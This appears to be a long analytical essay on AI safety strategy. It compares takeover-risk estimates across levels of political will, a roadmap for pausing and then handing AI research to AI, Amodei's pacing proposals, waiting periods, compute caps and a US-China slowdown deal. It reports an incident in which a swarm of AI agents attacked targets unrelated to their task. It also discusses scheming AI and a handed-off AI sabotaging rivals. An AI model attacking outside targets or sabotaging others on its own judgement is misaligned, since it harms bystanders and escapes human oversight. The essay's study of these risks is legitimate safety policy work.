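How much time safety researchers get depends on political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, including a Plan E that the title leaves out. The probabilities and risks in this table are his, as the AI safety researcher Charbel Raphael quotes them:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets | Probability of this situation | Risk of AI takeover |
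|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a mostly unwilling company | A limited amount of compute | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | 15% | 75% |

Under Plan A, governments would have time for a lot of safety research while AI advanced slowly. Under Plan C, the company would use its lead to prepare a quick and possibly "janky" handoff. Under Plan D, the team would get what safety research it could from the company's AI and try to make a handoff plausibly safe. Under Plan E, the main remaining task would be creating some political will.

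Multiplying each probability by its risk and adding the results gives the overall chance of a takeover:

0.05 × 7% + 0.10 × 13% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.45 × 45% + 0.15 × 75% ≈ 38%

More than half of this comes from Plan D. The risk falls by 25 points from Plan D to Plan C, which has a few months, but by only 13 points from Plan C to Plan A, which has ten years. These are one person's judgements, and the plans differ in more than time. For instance, a world whose governments cooperate may have seen clearer evidence of danger or have more competent leaders, so giving a Plan C company ten years would not necessarily reduce its risk to 7 percent.

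Raphael doubts the 13 percent estimate for Plan B because, if China is less than a year behind, the US government can't spend one to three years on safety and stay ahead unless it also slows China down. Greenblatt replied that the US might sabotage Chinese AI companies. Raphael then asked Claude to reconsider the estimate, and it gave about 27 percent. One model's answer to a critic's leading question is weak evidence, but Raphael's objection doesn't depend on it. The objection applies to any plan in which one country slows down alone for longer than its lead.

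### A roadmap for Plan C

Automated alignment research would have to work very fast under Plan C. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project describe their roadmap for this situation as rough research notes. They assume a responsible company is in the lead and a rival would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but they are inclined to keep going and accept a large risk of takeover for a better chance of winning.

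The roadmap has four phases:

1. During preparation, AI is too weak to be a major danger by itself, and too weak to transform safety research. This phase lasts until AI roughly triples the effective labour of AI researchers.
2. During mitigation and elicitation, the company keeps building more capable AI. Scheming is now plausible and could do serious harm, but AI is also very useful for safety research. The company tries to prevent the harm and get better research out of its agents.
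3. During the pause, the company stops raising its AI's general abilities and spends most of its lead on safety.
4. After handoff, AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, and they make the strategic decisions.

If Cotra is right that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, Anthropic may have reached the second phase, though her measure of speedup may differ slightly from the roadmap's.

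The pause begins at a threshold that Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, for "minimum handoff". An AI reaches Min-H when its general abilities would be enough for a handoff to work if it were also trustworthy. It must be able to automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work, perhaps after some narrow improvements. An AI could reach Min-H while scheming, so the company uses the pause to try to make it trustworthy enough for the handoff.

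The main reason to wait until then is that the company gets more research done each month as its AI improves. Researchers can also study the kind of AI they will have to trust, instead of a weaker one. But the company has to get through the earlier phases without losing control, so the argument relies on that risk being fairly low compared with the risk from more capable AI later.

The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. A handoff requires good judgement about hard-to-supervise questions, and if AI is slow to acquire it, the company will have to keep scaling for longer. By the time its AI reaches Min-H, it might be speeding up capability research enormously. The pause would then begin with AI much more dangerous than the company had planned for, and rivals might be gaining on the company faster.

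Greenblatt and Larsen would move the stopping point in some cases. A company with an unusually long lead could stop earlier and still have time left at Min-H. A company would also lose little of its lead by slowing down early if China's progress came mostly from leaked American models and methods, because China would slow down too. A company might instead go past Min-H if smarter agents would speed up safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that they would, because the agents would have to wait for people to check and understand their work.

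They would normally hand off at Min-H as well, once the company had made the AI trustworthy enough. They argue that AI could by then manage the situation better than people, largely because it works much faster. The company should keep some of its lead for after the handoff, so that the AI has time to align its successors. The AI would also have to deal with rivals. It could give them an alignment method, but a rival in a hurry would adopt it only if it took little extra time or money. Otherwise the AI would have to outrace them or stop them through regulation or sabotage.

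Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to scale too quickly and hand off to AI too late, because people will want to stay involved. The handoff may happen without anyone deciding on it, as people officially stay in charge but become too slow to follow what the AI is doing. Greenblatt and Larsen would rather have the company measure the thresholds, notice when it is crossing them, and give AI authority deliberately if that is better than the alternatives.

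A responsible company could also stop racing for good, let its rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety research. It could give away the results and show governments that it took the danger seriously. Greenblatt and Larsen think this may well turn out to have been the right choice, but they don't expect chief executives to accept it. Another objection is that rivals might not use the techniques, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a company should be suspicious of this argument because it is convenient for anyone who wants to keep racing.

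Greenblatt and Larsen write that even if a company followed the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI would arguably be the most likely outcome, and they expect companies to do something much less reasonable. This is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent risk that Greenblatt gave Plan C in 2025. The most likely of several outcomes can have a probability below 50 percent, and the roadmap allows for a lead of only one month, which may explain part of the difference. Neither the 20 percent figure nor the claim about the roadmap looks like a precise estimate.

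### From an open letter to a six-week delay

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier AI development or halt it for a while. It promised to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules rather than private companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

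In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability appears, in one country or worldwide. The tools the employees asked for are easier to agree on than when to slow down or by how much.

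Amodei went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that companies must slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

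Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much from the models available then. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He therefore believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment.

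He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

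In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

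*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) explains how an auditor could enforce such a rule without seeing the model. The developer would send the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers set by training). The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. It could continue training in the meantime, because banning this would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The wait might start at 10 days and grow to 90, since some problems appear only when many agents work together or one agent works for a long time.

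In the November essay, Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the delay the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before pretraining began, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

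Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third pointed to other sacrifices described in the essay, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The same commenter noted that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time in the autumn, though because of safety problems.

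### Why a long wait buys so little time

Forecasters have estimated how far these measures would push back various milestones:

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
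| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The others come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both sources use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

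Going six weeks without a large training run sets Anthropic back only a few days because its research continues in the meantime. A model that starts training in January can use whatever better methods the company has found since November, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than his model suggests.

A waiting period has a similar weakness. Researchers can continue with the best model that has already finished its wait, and as Gould and Bostock point out, that model is only slightly behind. METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, give a sense of the difference:

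horizon of an older model = newest horizon × 2^(−age in months / 3.6)

A model 14 days older than the newest one would have about 91 percent of its horizon, and one 60 days older would have about 68 percent. A researcher would notice the 60-day gap but could still get a lot done.

A 60-day wait nevertheless delays superintelligence by more than 60 days, because somewhat weaker agents take longer to produce each new model, which then starts its own wait later. The rule does little at today's pace but would do much more in a runaway acceleration. If horizons doubled every month, a model two months old would have only a quarter of the newest model's horizon. Amodei aptly calls the waiting period "a control rod", after the device that limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

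Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait is generous in assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A real law would probably cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, and companies could try to keep each upgrade below the limit.

All these numbers also depend on how quickly AI would progress without any wait. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, about how fast AI's research judgement improves. AI researchers need to judge whether a result from a small experiment will hold at larger scale, which they can test, and whether a better score reflects anything they really want, which is hard to supervise. If AI improves equally fast at both, ronbodkin's version of the model gives June 2027 as the date when AI can do nearly all white-collar work better than top experts.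 If it improves only a sixth as fast at the second, the date moves to February 2029.

That assumption alone accounts for a 20-month difference, several times longer than a 60- to 90-day wait. The later date would help alignment less than it seems, because much alignment research depends on the same kind of judgement. The AI that could safely do that research might therefore arrive later too. Both versions also assume that computing power grows by about 180 percent a year whatever happens, so neither allows for a financial crash or for a surge of investment as AI improves.

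Counting days of delay also misses some of what a slowdown achieves. Anthropic wanted its six weeks for security and alignment work, and if better security prevents the theft of a model, it may preserve months of lead. A waiting period also ensures that people test a model before it starts helping to build its successor. Lifland adds that even a 14-day wait gives companies practice at pacing themselves.

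### Slower than a waiting period

Stronger measures could gain more time. Larsen and Dean estimate that their compute reallocation plan, which limits capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this most likely won't be enough to prevent a takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

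*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo, two members of the same group, concludes that limits on compute are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Limits on compute slow research at once, while waiting periods have more effect later. If politics were no obstacle, the two writers would use both measures.

Lifland and colleagues set out four options for the United States, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to carry out:

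- Companies stop improving frontier models for a while, for example by spending all their compute on serving customers.
- Companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research.
- Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research.
- Companies keep their risk below a maximum that independent assessors measure.

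They would choose either the compute minimums or the age limit, not both. To count a project towards the minimum for safety research, companies would have to publish its code and results, with limited exceptions. This would discourage them from relabelling capability research as safety research, because few would want to publish their best capability work. Auditors could check for publication instead of having to decide whether a project was really about safety.

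A maximum risk comes closest to what people care about, but it requires assessments that nobody can yet make reliably. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month. That sounds strict, yet a company that ran exactly this risk would accumulate about 11 percent in a year and 45 percent in five:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11% and 1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

### A year or two, or many years

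Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree that AI is advancing too fast. They support many of the same measures, including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Their main disagreements look like this:

| | Amodei | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Making the risk very small would take many years |
| Pausing | Infeasible and undesirable | The US should pause AI research as soon as possible |
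| China | Seek coordination, but keep export controls and don't let authoritarian states build AI first | Negotiate a slowdown; if talks fail, go as slowly as possible without losing |
| Method | Hold back models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities | Limit the compute for capability research first |

The disagreement about time is partly about how much risk is acceptable. Greenblatt's 2025 estimates put the risk of AI takeover at 20 percent under a plan with a few months for safety, 13 percent with one to three years, and 7 percent with ten years. If time were the only difference between those plans, an extra year or two would remove about a third of the risk. That supports Amodei's claim that a short delay would be worth a lot. But the remaining 13 percent is still higher than the "very small" risks that Amodei says the right choices can achieve.

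The two sides also disagree about how much AI can speed up alignment research. Lifland says that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with the companies' plans to have AI do much of the research. If AI made research 8.5 times faster, two years would yield 17 years' worth of work. Lifland can be right only if alignment needs more than 17 years of work, or if the speed-up is much smaller for the work that matters most. Amodei's position requires that the extra work go into problems that time and better experiments can solve.

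Amodei's proposals may be too weak even by his own standard. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals, in their present form, would not gain an extra year or two. A 60-day wait adds about four months. Amodei would let a government agency extend the wait substantially. The AI Futures Project's nine-month version would add much more time, but it would also burden a company or an industry much more.

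Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that competent, moderately cautious people can make AI safe. He accepts that this approach works for most problems with today's systems but doubts whether it will work for superintelligence. He also thinks that Anthropic's effort to outdo its rivals on safety encourages them to race on capabilities as well, since Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. If the best safety practices are still far from adequate, getting everyone to adopt them is not worth a faster race.

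Whether the US can slow down without falling behind China depends partly on what the American lead consists of. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having about nine times as much AI compute matters more than being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more work, extra compute means more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers across the economy. The US could therefore slow its research and still be stronger than China, provided that export controls hold. Parrack also considers that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, or that the US might misjudge its lead and fall behind.

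A US slowdown would probably slow China as well. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, and might also steal models and methods. They would gain less from either if American models were less advanced. These arguments make a domestic slowdown of some months, and perhaps longer, look more practical than the usual talk of a race suggests, but they don't show that the United States could slow down alone for ten years.

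### The deal in *AI 2040*

To gain many years, the AI Futures Project proposes an agreement between the United States and China. In its scenario, the two countries make the deal in 2029, just in time to prevent superintelligence from arriving in 2030. AI then advances slowly until 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The deal would forbid a rapid intelligence explosion driven by automated AI research, as the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Progress would continue at closer to its historical pace. Companies would have to publish all their AI research so that governments could monitor it and enforce the rules. Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could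 destroy the other's computing facilities if the deal broke down, much as nuclear powers deter each other.

Kokotajlo thinks that under race conditions, people are more likely than not to lose control of AI systems, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex to understand. More time and open research would help with both problems. Alignment researchers would have time to repeat failed work, and outsiders could check the results.

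Few people expect Plan A to happen, including those who wrote it. They put its chance at 3 to 15 percent and Plan D's at 25 to 50 percent, according to the Japanese website Timewell. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America. The scenario is partly meant to set a minimum standard, so that anyone with a different AI policy should be able to say where it leads and whether that outcome is at least as good.

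The White House has established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step towards cooperation that Amodei welcomed. But reporting an accident to a rival is much easier than letting it inspect your data centres.

Verification is the most technical difficulty. In the supplements to their compute proposal, Larsen and Dean admit that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a 15 percent limit on capability research could secretly use 21 percent, two-fifths more than its allowance, which would weaken a slowdown but not destroy it.

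But auditors can only count the compute they know about. A government might hide a data centre, or a small laboratory might find a new kind of AI that needed far less compute. Defenders of the plan reply that such leaps have been rare, and that most improvements in methods work only at large scale. That is reassuring for the first few years of a deal. Over ten years, though, even a small yearly chance of such a discovery would add up, and open research would make any breakthrough easier to copy.

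Some of the doubts are political. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post points out that political leaders would first have to accept that there is a race to superintelligence, and that AI policy is therefore part of relations with China. Most politicians see the two as separate subjects. The reader also thinks that a government frightened enough to make such a deal would probably take over its AI companies, and that leaving them in private hands would be hard to reconcile with it.

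The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a stricter agreement, Plan S, which would prevent superintelligence until people could develop it safely. Its supporters acknowledge drawbacks that would make it hard to win support for either agreement. The world would go without some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose sensitive information. They also accept some risk of strengthening authoritarian governments, though they think this risk is smaller than on the current path.

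A deal must also last. By one critic's reading, the AI Futures Project expects its agreement to break down eventually, and wants the slowdown mainly so that alignment research can get ahead of AI's abilities first. If the agreement collapsed early, no company would have much of a lead to use for safety work, because the plan deliberately lets dozens of companies catch up. They would at least share several years of published alignment research, but each would have to decide whether to use it in the middle of a new race.

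## Choosing among safety plans

Researchers, funders and governments have to choose a plan before they know how much time or cooperation they will get. The plan that would work best in ideal conditions may achieve nothing in the conditions they actually face, but if they prepare only for a race, they may waste the extra time a slowdown would give them. Two older results, one from economics and one from moral philosophy, help with this choice.

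### When half of a good plan is worse than none

An economy is efficient when it meets a set of conditions that include competition in every industry and prices that cover every cost, including pollution. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, shows that if an economy can't meet one of these conditions, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy and can do harm.

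Suppose one company makes all of a country's paint, and buyers want Q units when the price is 10 − Q dollars. Each unit costs $2 to make and does $5 of damage to a river. The monopoly makes only 4 units to keep the price up.

| | Units | Value to buyers | Production cost | Pollution | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 4 | $32 | $8 | $20 | $4 |
| Competition | 8 | $48 | $16 | $40 | −$8 |
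| Competition and a $5 pollution charge | 3 | $25.50 | $6 | $15 | $4.50 |

Competition plus a pollution charge gives the best result, but competition alone is worse than the monopoly, which had been limiting pollution by accident.

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a similar problem in AI, which it calls the "dangerous valley". A developer does not suffer all the harm a failure causes, so making a system somewhat more aligned may lead the developer to deploy it while it is still too dangerous for society to benefit.

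In a hypothetical case, a failure would cost the developer $100 million and society as a whole $1 billion, while deployment would earn the developer $10 million and be worth $20 million to society. The developer would deploy once the chance of failure fell below 10 percent, but society would benefit only once it fell below 2 percent. If researchers reduced the chance from 15 to 5 percent, the developer would deploy the system and society would lose $30 million on average. If they reduced it to 1 percent, society would gain $10 million on average.

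Some of the research that agents already do well could raise the overall risk. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents reduced failures that customers notice, such as sycophancy and prompt injection. Those improvements help if a company would have deployed the model anyway, but they could make things worse if they persuade it to deploy a model that might still be scheming. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* recommends that public-interest institutions focus on alignment that reduces large-scale risks. Companies already have good reason to pay for the improvements their customers want.

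Following only half of a slowdown plan can also be worse than following none of it. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the extra lead time on safety. *AI 2040* raises the concern that a government would carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). The result would be all the dangers of the present race and a higher risk of war.

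The same reasoning applies to a company that builds stronger AI on the promise of a later pause. Under Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, scaling quickly makes sense if the pause follows, but without the pause it only makes the danger arrive sooner.

### Professor Procrastinate

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter invented Professor Procrastinate for a 1986 paper, *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. An editor asks him to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified who will write an adequate one.

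Possibilists think he should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and then write the review. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he should decline, because of what he would actually do after accepting.

A company that plans to build powerful AI and then pause is in much the same position. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if it builds the AI and pauses, 50 percent if it builds the AI and doesn't pause, and 65 percent if it stays out of the race. These numbers are invented. If q is the chance that it will really pause, then:

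P(good outcome | it builds) = q × 80% + (1 − q) × 50%

Building is better than staying out only if q is above 50 percent. If q is 30 percent, building gives a 59 percent chance of a good outcome, so the company should stay out, even though its best option would be to build and pause.

The evidence about q is mixed. OpenAI reportedly broke its promise of compute for safety work, while Anthropic delayed a training run. But that delay probably set Anthropic back only a few days, whereas the pause in the roadmap would use up most of the company's lead when its AI was worth more than ever. We should therefore expect q to be lower than a company's current good intentions suggest.

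Critics of actualism say it lets people off too easily, because the professor can use his own laziness as an excuse. Jackson and Pargetter reply that he also does wrong by not accepting and writing the review, which he could have done. This dispute is mainly about how to judge the professor, and either way, an editor who knows his habits should ask somebody else. Funders, employees and governments are in the editor's position when a company asks for their support based on a pause it has not yet made.

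A law, or an outside body with the power to stop training, could also make it harder for a company to put off a planned pause. If this raised q from 30 to 70 percent, building would give a 71 percent chance of a good outcome and be a better choice than staying out. A company that intends to pause gives up little by agreeing to this in advance, so its refusal would be a reason to lower q.

The companies' best reply is that if one of them declined to build, a more reckless rival would take its place. If so, the chance of a good outcome if the company stays out might be 45 percent instead of 65, and building would be better even if the company never paused. The argument for building therefore depends at least as much on how bad the rivals are as on the promised pause, and every company in the race has a reason to think badly of its rivals.

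### Three projects and five levels of political will

Expected value is a way to compare projects without knowing which conditions will arise. A project's expected value is the sum, across levels of political will, of each level's probability multiplied by the amount the project would reduce risk there. In 2025, Greenblatt gave Plans A to E probabilities of 5, 10, 25, 45 and 15 percent, with takeover risks of 7, 13, 20, 45 and 75 percent.

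Consider three projects that cost the same. Their effects are invented:

- A theory programme needs ten years. Under Plan A it removes 80 percent of the remaining risk, and under the other plans it achieves nothing.
- Better tools for checking agents' research reduce the risk by one percentage point under every plan.
- An advocacy campaign has a 5 percent chance of turning Plan D into Plan C, by persuading the leading company to spend its lead on safety. It has no other effect.

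| Project | Reduction under Plan A | Average reduction under Plan D | Expected reduction overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory programme | 5.6 points | 0 | 0.28 points |
| Checking tools | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Advocacy campaign | 0 | 1.25 points | 0.56 points |

In the best conditions, the theory programme does much more than the others, and advocacy adds nothing because the political will already exists. By expected value, the checking tools rank first and the theory programme ranks last.

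On Greenblatt's numbers, no version of the theory programme could do much better. Plan A has a 5 percent chance of happening and a 7 percent risk, so even a project that removed all of that risk would reduce the overall risk by only 0.35 percentage points. A project that worked only under Plan D could match that by reducing the risk there from 45 to 44.2 percent. This fits Greenblatt's advice to work mainly on Plans C and D.

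But fairly small changes to the inputs can put any of the three projects first:

| Assumption changed | Theory | Tools | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| The tools help half as much | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Advocacy has a 10% chance of success | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Plan A has a 15% chance (Plan D 35%) and a 30% risk | 3.60 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Extra months don't help, only extra years | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0 |

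The fourth row uses real estimates for Plan A. Hamamoto reports that the *AI 2040* team put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent and the risk of takeover under it at 19 to 30 percent. Greenblatt is a member of that team, so he has evidently become more pessimistic about Plan A since 2025. If a long slowdown would still leave a lot of risk, the theory programme has much more risk to remove. The row uses the top of both ranges, which favours the programme. At the bottom of both, the programme would be worth only about 0.46 points.

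In the last row, the tools help only under Plans A and B, and turning Plan D into Plan C achieves nothing. All three projects then look poor. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would be worth 0.38 points, more than any of them.

Members of the *AI 2040* team disagree sharply about how much a few months would help. Hamamoto reports estimates of takeover risk under Plan C ranging from about 20 percent (Greenblatt) to about 70 percent (Larsen and Kokotajlo). Lifland's median estimates are 75 percent under Plan D, 60 percent under Plan C and 28 percent under Plan A, so going from D to C removes 15 points and going from C to A removes 32. On Greenblatt's 2025 numbers, the same steps remove 25 and 13. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt should therefore concentrate on winning a few months inside the leading company, while someone who agrees with Lifland has a much stronger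 reason to hold out for an international agreement. The slight differences in how the two sets of plans are defined can't account for a gap this large.

The projects also affect each other's value. If advocates raised the chance of Plan A from 5 to 15 percent, the theory programme would become three times as valuable. If a funder had rejected that programme too early, researchers might have little to build on when a slowdown succeeded. The first million dollars spent on any project also usually achieves more than the tenth. Both are reasons to fund several projects, though not necessarily equally.

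### What people recommend

Much of the disagreement between the published recommendations comes from different views of these same inputs. Hobbhahn wants safety researchers to start automating their work as soon as possible. Carlsmith thinks people should try extremely hard to make automated alignment research succeed, because he doubts the world will manage a long pause. He thinks that with only a little extra time, the outlook depends heavily on whether people can automate the research safely. If there were a great deal of time, he would go as far as possible with the labour people can trust most, which would probably be human for a while.

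A team that starts early may spend a year building tools around a weak model, then find that the next model makes them unnecessary. Carlsmith accepts that people could waste time this way, and he does not say how to divide effort between automating safety research and doing it directly. Tools that work with any model, and records of how experts judge research, are less likely to become obsolete.

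A grant's value also depends on what would happen without it. Cotton-Barratt expects companies to build agents that can run alignment experiments anyway, so a grant that makes such an agent available a month sooner adds only that month of use. The same money might instead pay for a good way to measure honesty that no company would have developed, which agents could use in every later experiment.

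Cotton-Barratt would rather help automate conceptual research. People could collect training data for it, get more out of existing records of conceptual work, or design benchmarks that test whether an AI is good at it. Even a good idea for a benchmark would help, if somebody else could build it. Cotton-Barratt warns that AI with this ability might contribute to some dangerous technologies, but thinks speeding up its development would probably do more good than harm.

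This advice assumes that companies will use research agents for alignment once they have them. Dickens predicts that companies will use nearly all of their agents for capabilities. If he is right, outsiders may have little reason to build better agents but good reason to secure compute and access to agents for safety researchers.

The AI Futures Project puts a slowdown first. Lifland writes that the main goal should be to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people are highly confident that they know how to build it safely. The project estimates that a slowdown could add a lot of safety research. Plan D would allow 200 researcher-years and Plan A a million, according to Hamamoto, and safety researchers would have 200,000 times as much compute under Plan A. Yet by Lifland's median estimates, all this would reduce the risk of takeover only from 75 to 28 percent. Either the problem is very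 hard, or much of the remaining risk comes from things that more research can't fix, such as the agreement breaking down.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would need ways to monitor frontier development and enforce restrictions on it, which could also help against terrorism and other threats. People who disagree about alignment could therefore support an off switch, and governments could build it before deciding whether to use it. In the earlier example, it might make Plan A more likely and would also be useful if that plan failed.

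The two organisations differ on what should follow. *AI 2040* says the institute's Plan S might be better than Plan A. Plan S is also simpler, so inexpert regulators would be less likely to get it wrong. But *AI 2040* warns that even a well-run shutdown could collapse within a decade or so. Researchers would then enter the next race with less safety research than under Plan A, because they would have had only older, weaker models to study. The choice depends on how long an agreement between the United States and China would last, and how much researchers could learn about alignment without more capable AI.

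Dickens instead complains that most plans depend on too many things going right. He considers Google DeepMind's 2025 plan the best from any leading company, but counts at least eight conditions it depends on. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding given the others, the chance that all eight hold would be 43 percent. He wants broader plans, in which one action works if condition A holds, another works even if A fails, and a third works if both A and B fail.

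If three independent routes each had a 43 percent chance of working, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one worked. But extra routes add much less if they share a cause of failure. For example, a company's careless leaders could neglect AI control, better alignment and internal audits. A broad plan needs at least one route that someone other than those leaders can carry out, such as a law or work by an outside laboratory.

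Dickens notes that an international halt seems to depend on fewer conditions than other strategies. However, a plan that needs one very unlikely condition can be less likely to succeed than a plan that needs eight likely ones. He accepts this in a footnote, saying that what matters is the chance that all of a plan's conditions hold.

On Redwood Research's blog, Shlegeris suggests that when companies act under pressure from people with different priorities, safety advocates rate measures by political feasibility, meaning how much of their own resources the advocates would have to spend to get each one implemented. Five years ago, he thought solving misalignment would take fundamental new insights. He now thinks that some 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the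 time or desire to implement.

Suppose one measure reduces risk by 5 points and costs the company very little, but is so technical that getting it adopted would take ten years of advocacy. Another reduces risk by 3 points and costs the company more, but would take only three years because journalists and legislators understand it. Although the first is the better deal for the company, the second reduces risk twice as much per year of advocacy, by 1 point instead of 0.5.

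This way of choosing could lead people to ask for too little. Shlegeris worries that taking the companies' point of view has biased him towards thinking about what people can do with weak influence, and away from how to change the companies' behaviour substantially. He has become less keen on relying on a handful of employees to adopt techniques that require few resources, and keener on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. What is politically achievable can also change within months. In 2025, few people would have expected the chief executive of a leading AI company to call for a legal speed limit on AI research, as Amodei did in November 2026.

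### Does the proposal make the race worse?

Promoting automated alignment research might do harm even if the research would work. Companies could use it as an excuse to build more dangerous AI, claiming that this is safe because the AI will solve alignment. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen, but he argues that people should judge whether the idea is good separately from the effects of spreading it. If it is good, he says, they should say so and find other ways to prevent its misuse.

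That is the right way to judge whether the idea is true, but it does not settle whether to promote it. An actualist would say that someone deciding whether to publicly support a company's plan should count the effects of that support, including its use as an excuse. An unconditional endorsement is easy to quote in defence of almost anything, so advocates can limit the damage by making their support conditional. For instance, they could say which test results would show that the plan was failing and what the company should then stop doing.

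A related worry is that if everyone expects AI to solve the problem, fewer people may do the work that has to come first. Carlsmith shares this concern. He says that human labour matters a great deal before automation, and that a plan has to describe in detail how people would responsibly hand work over to AI. But he objects to the common jibe that people want AI to "do our alignment homework", since nobody makes the same complaint when AI does capability research or cancer research. The comparison answers the charge of laziness, but nothing would show whether an alignment method had worked as clearly as a patient's recovery shows whether a cancer drug works.

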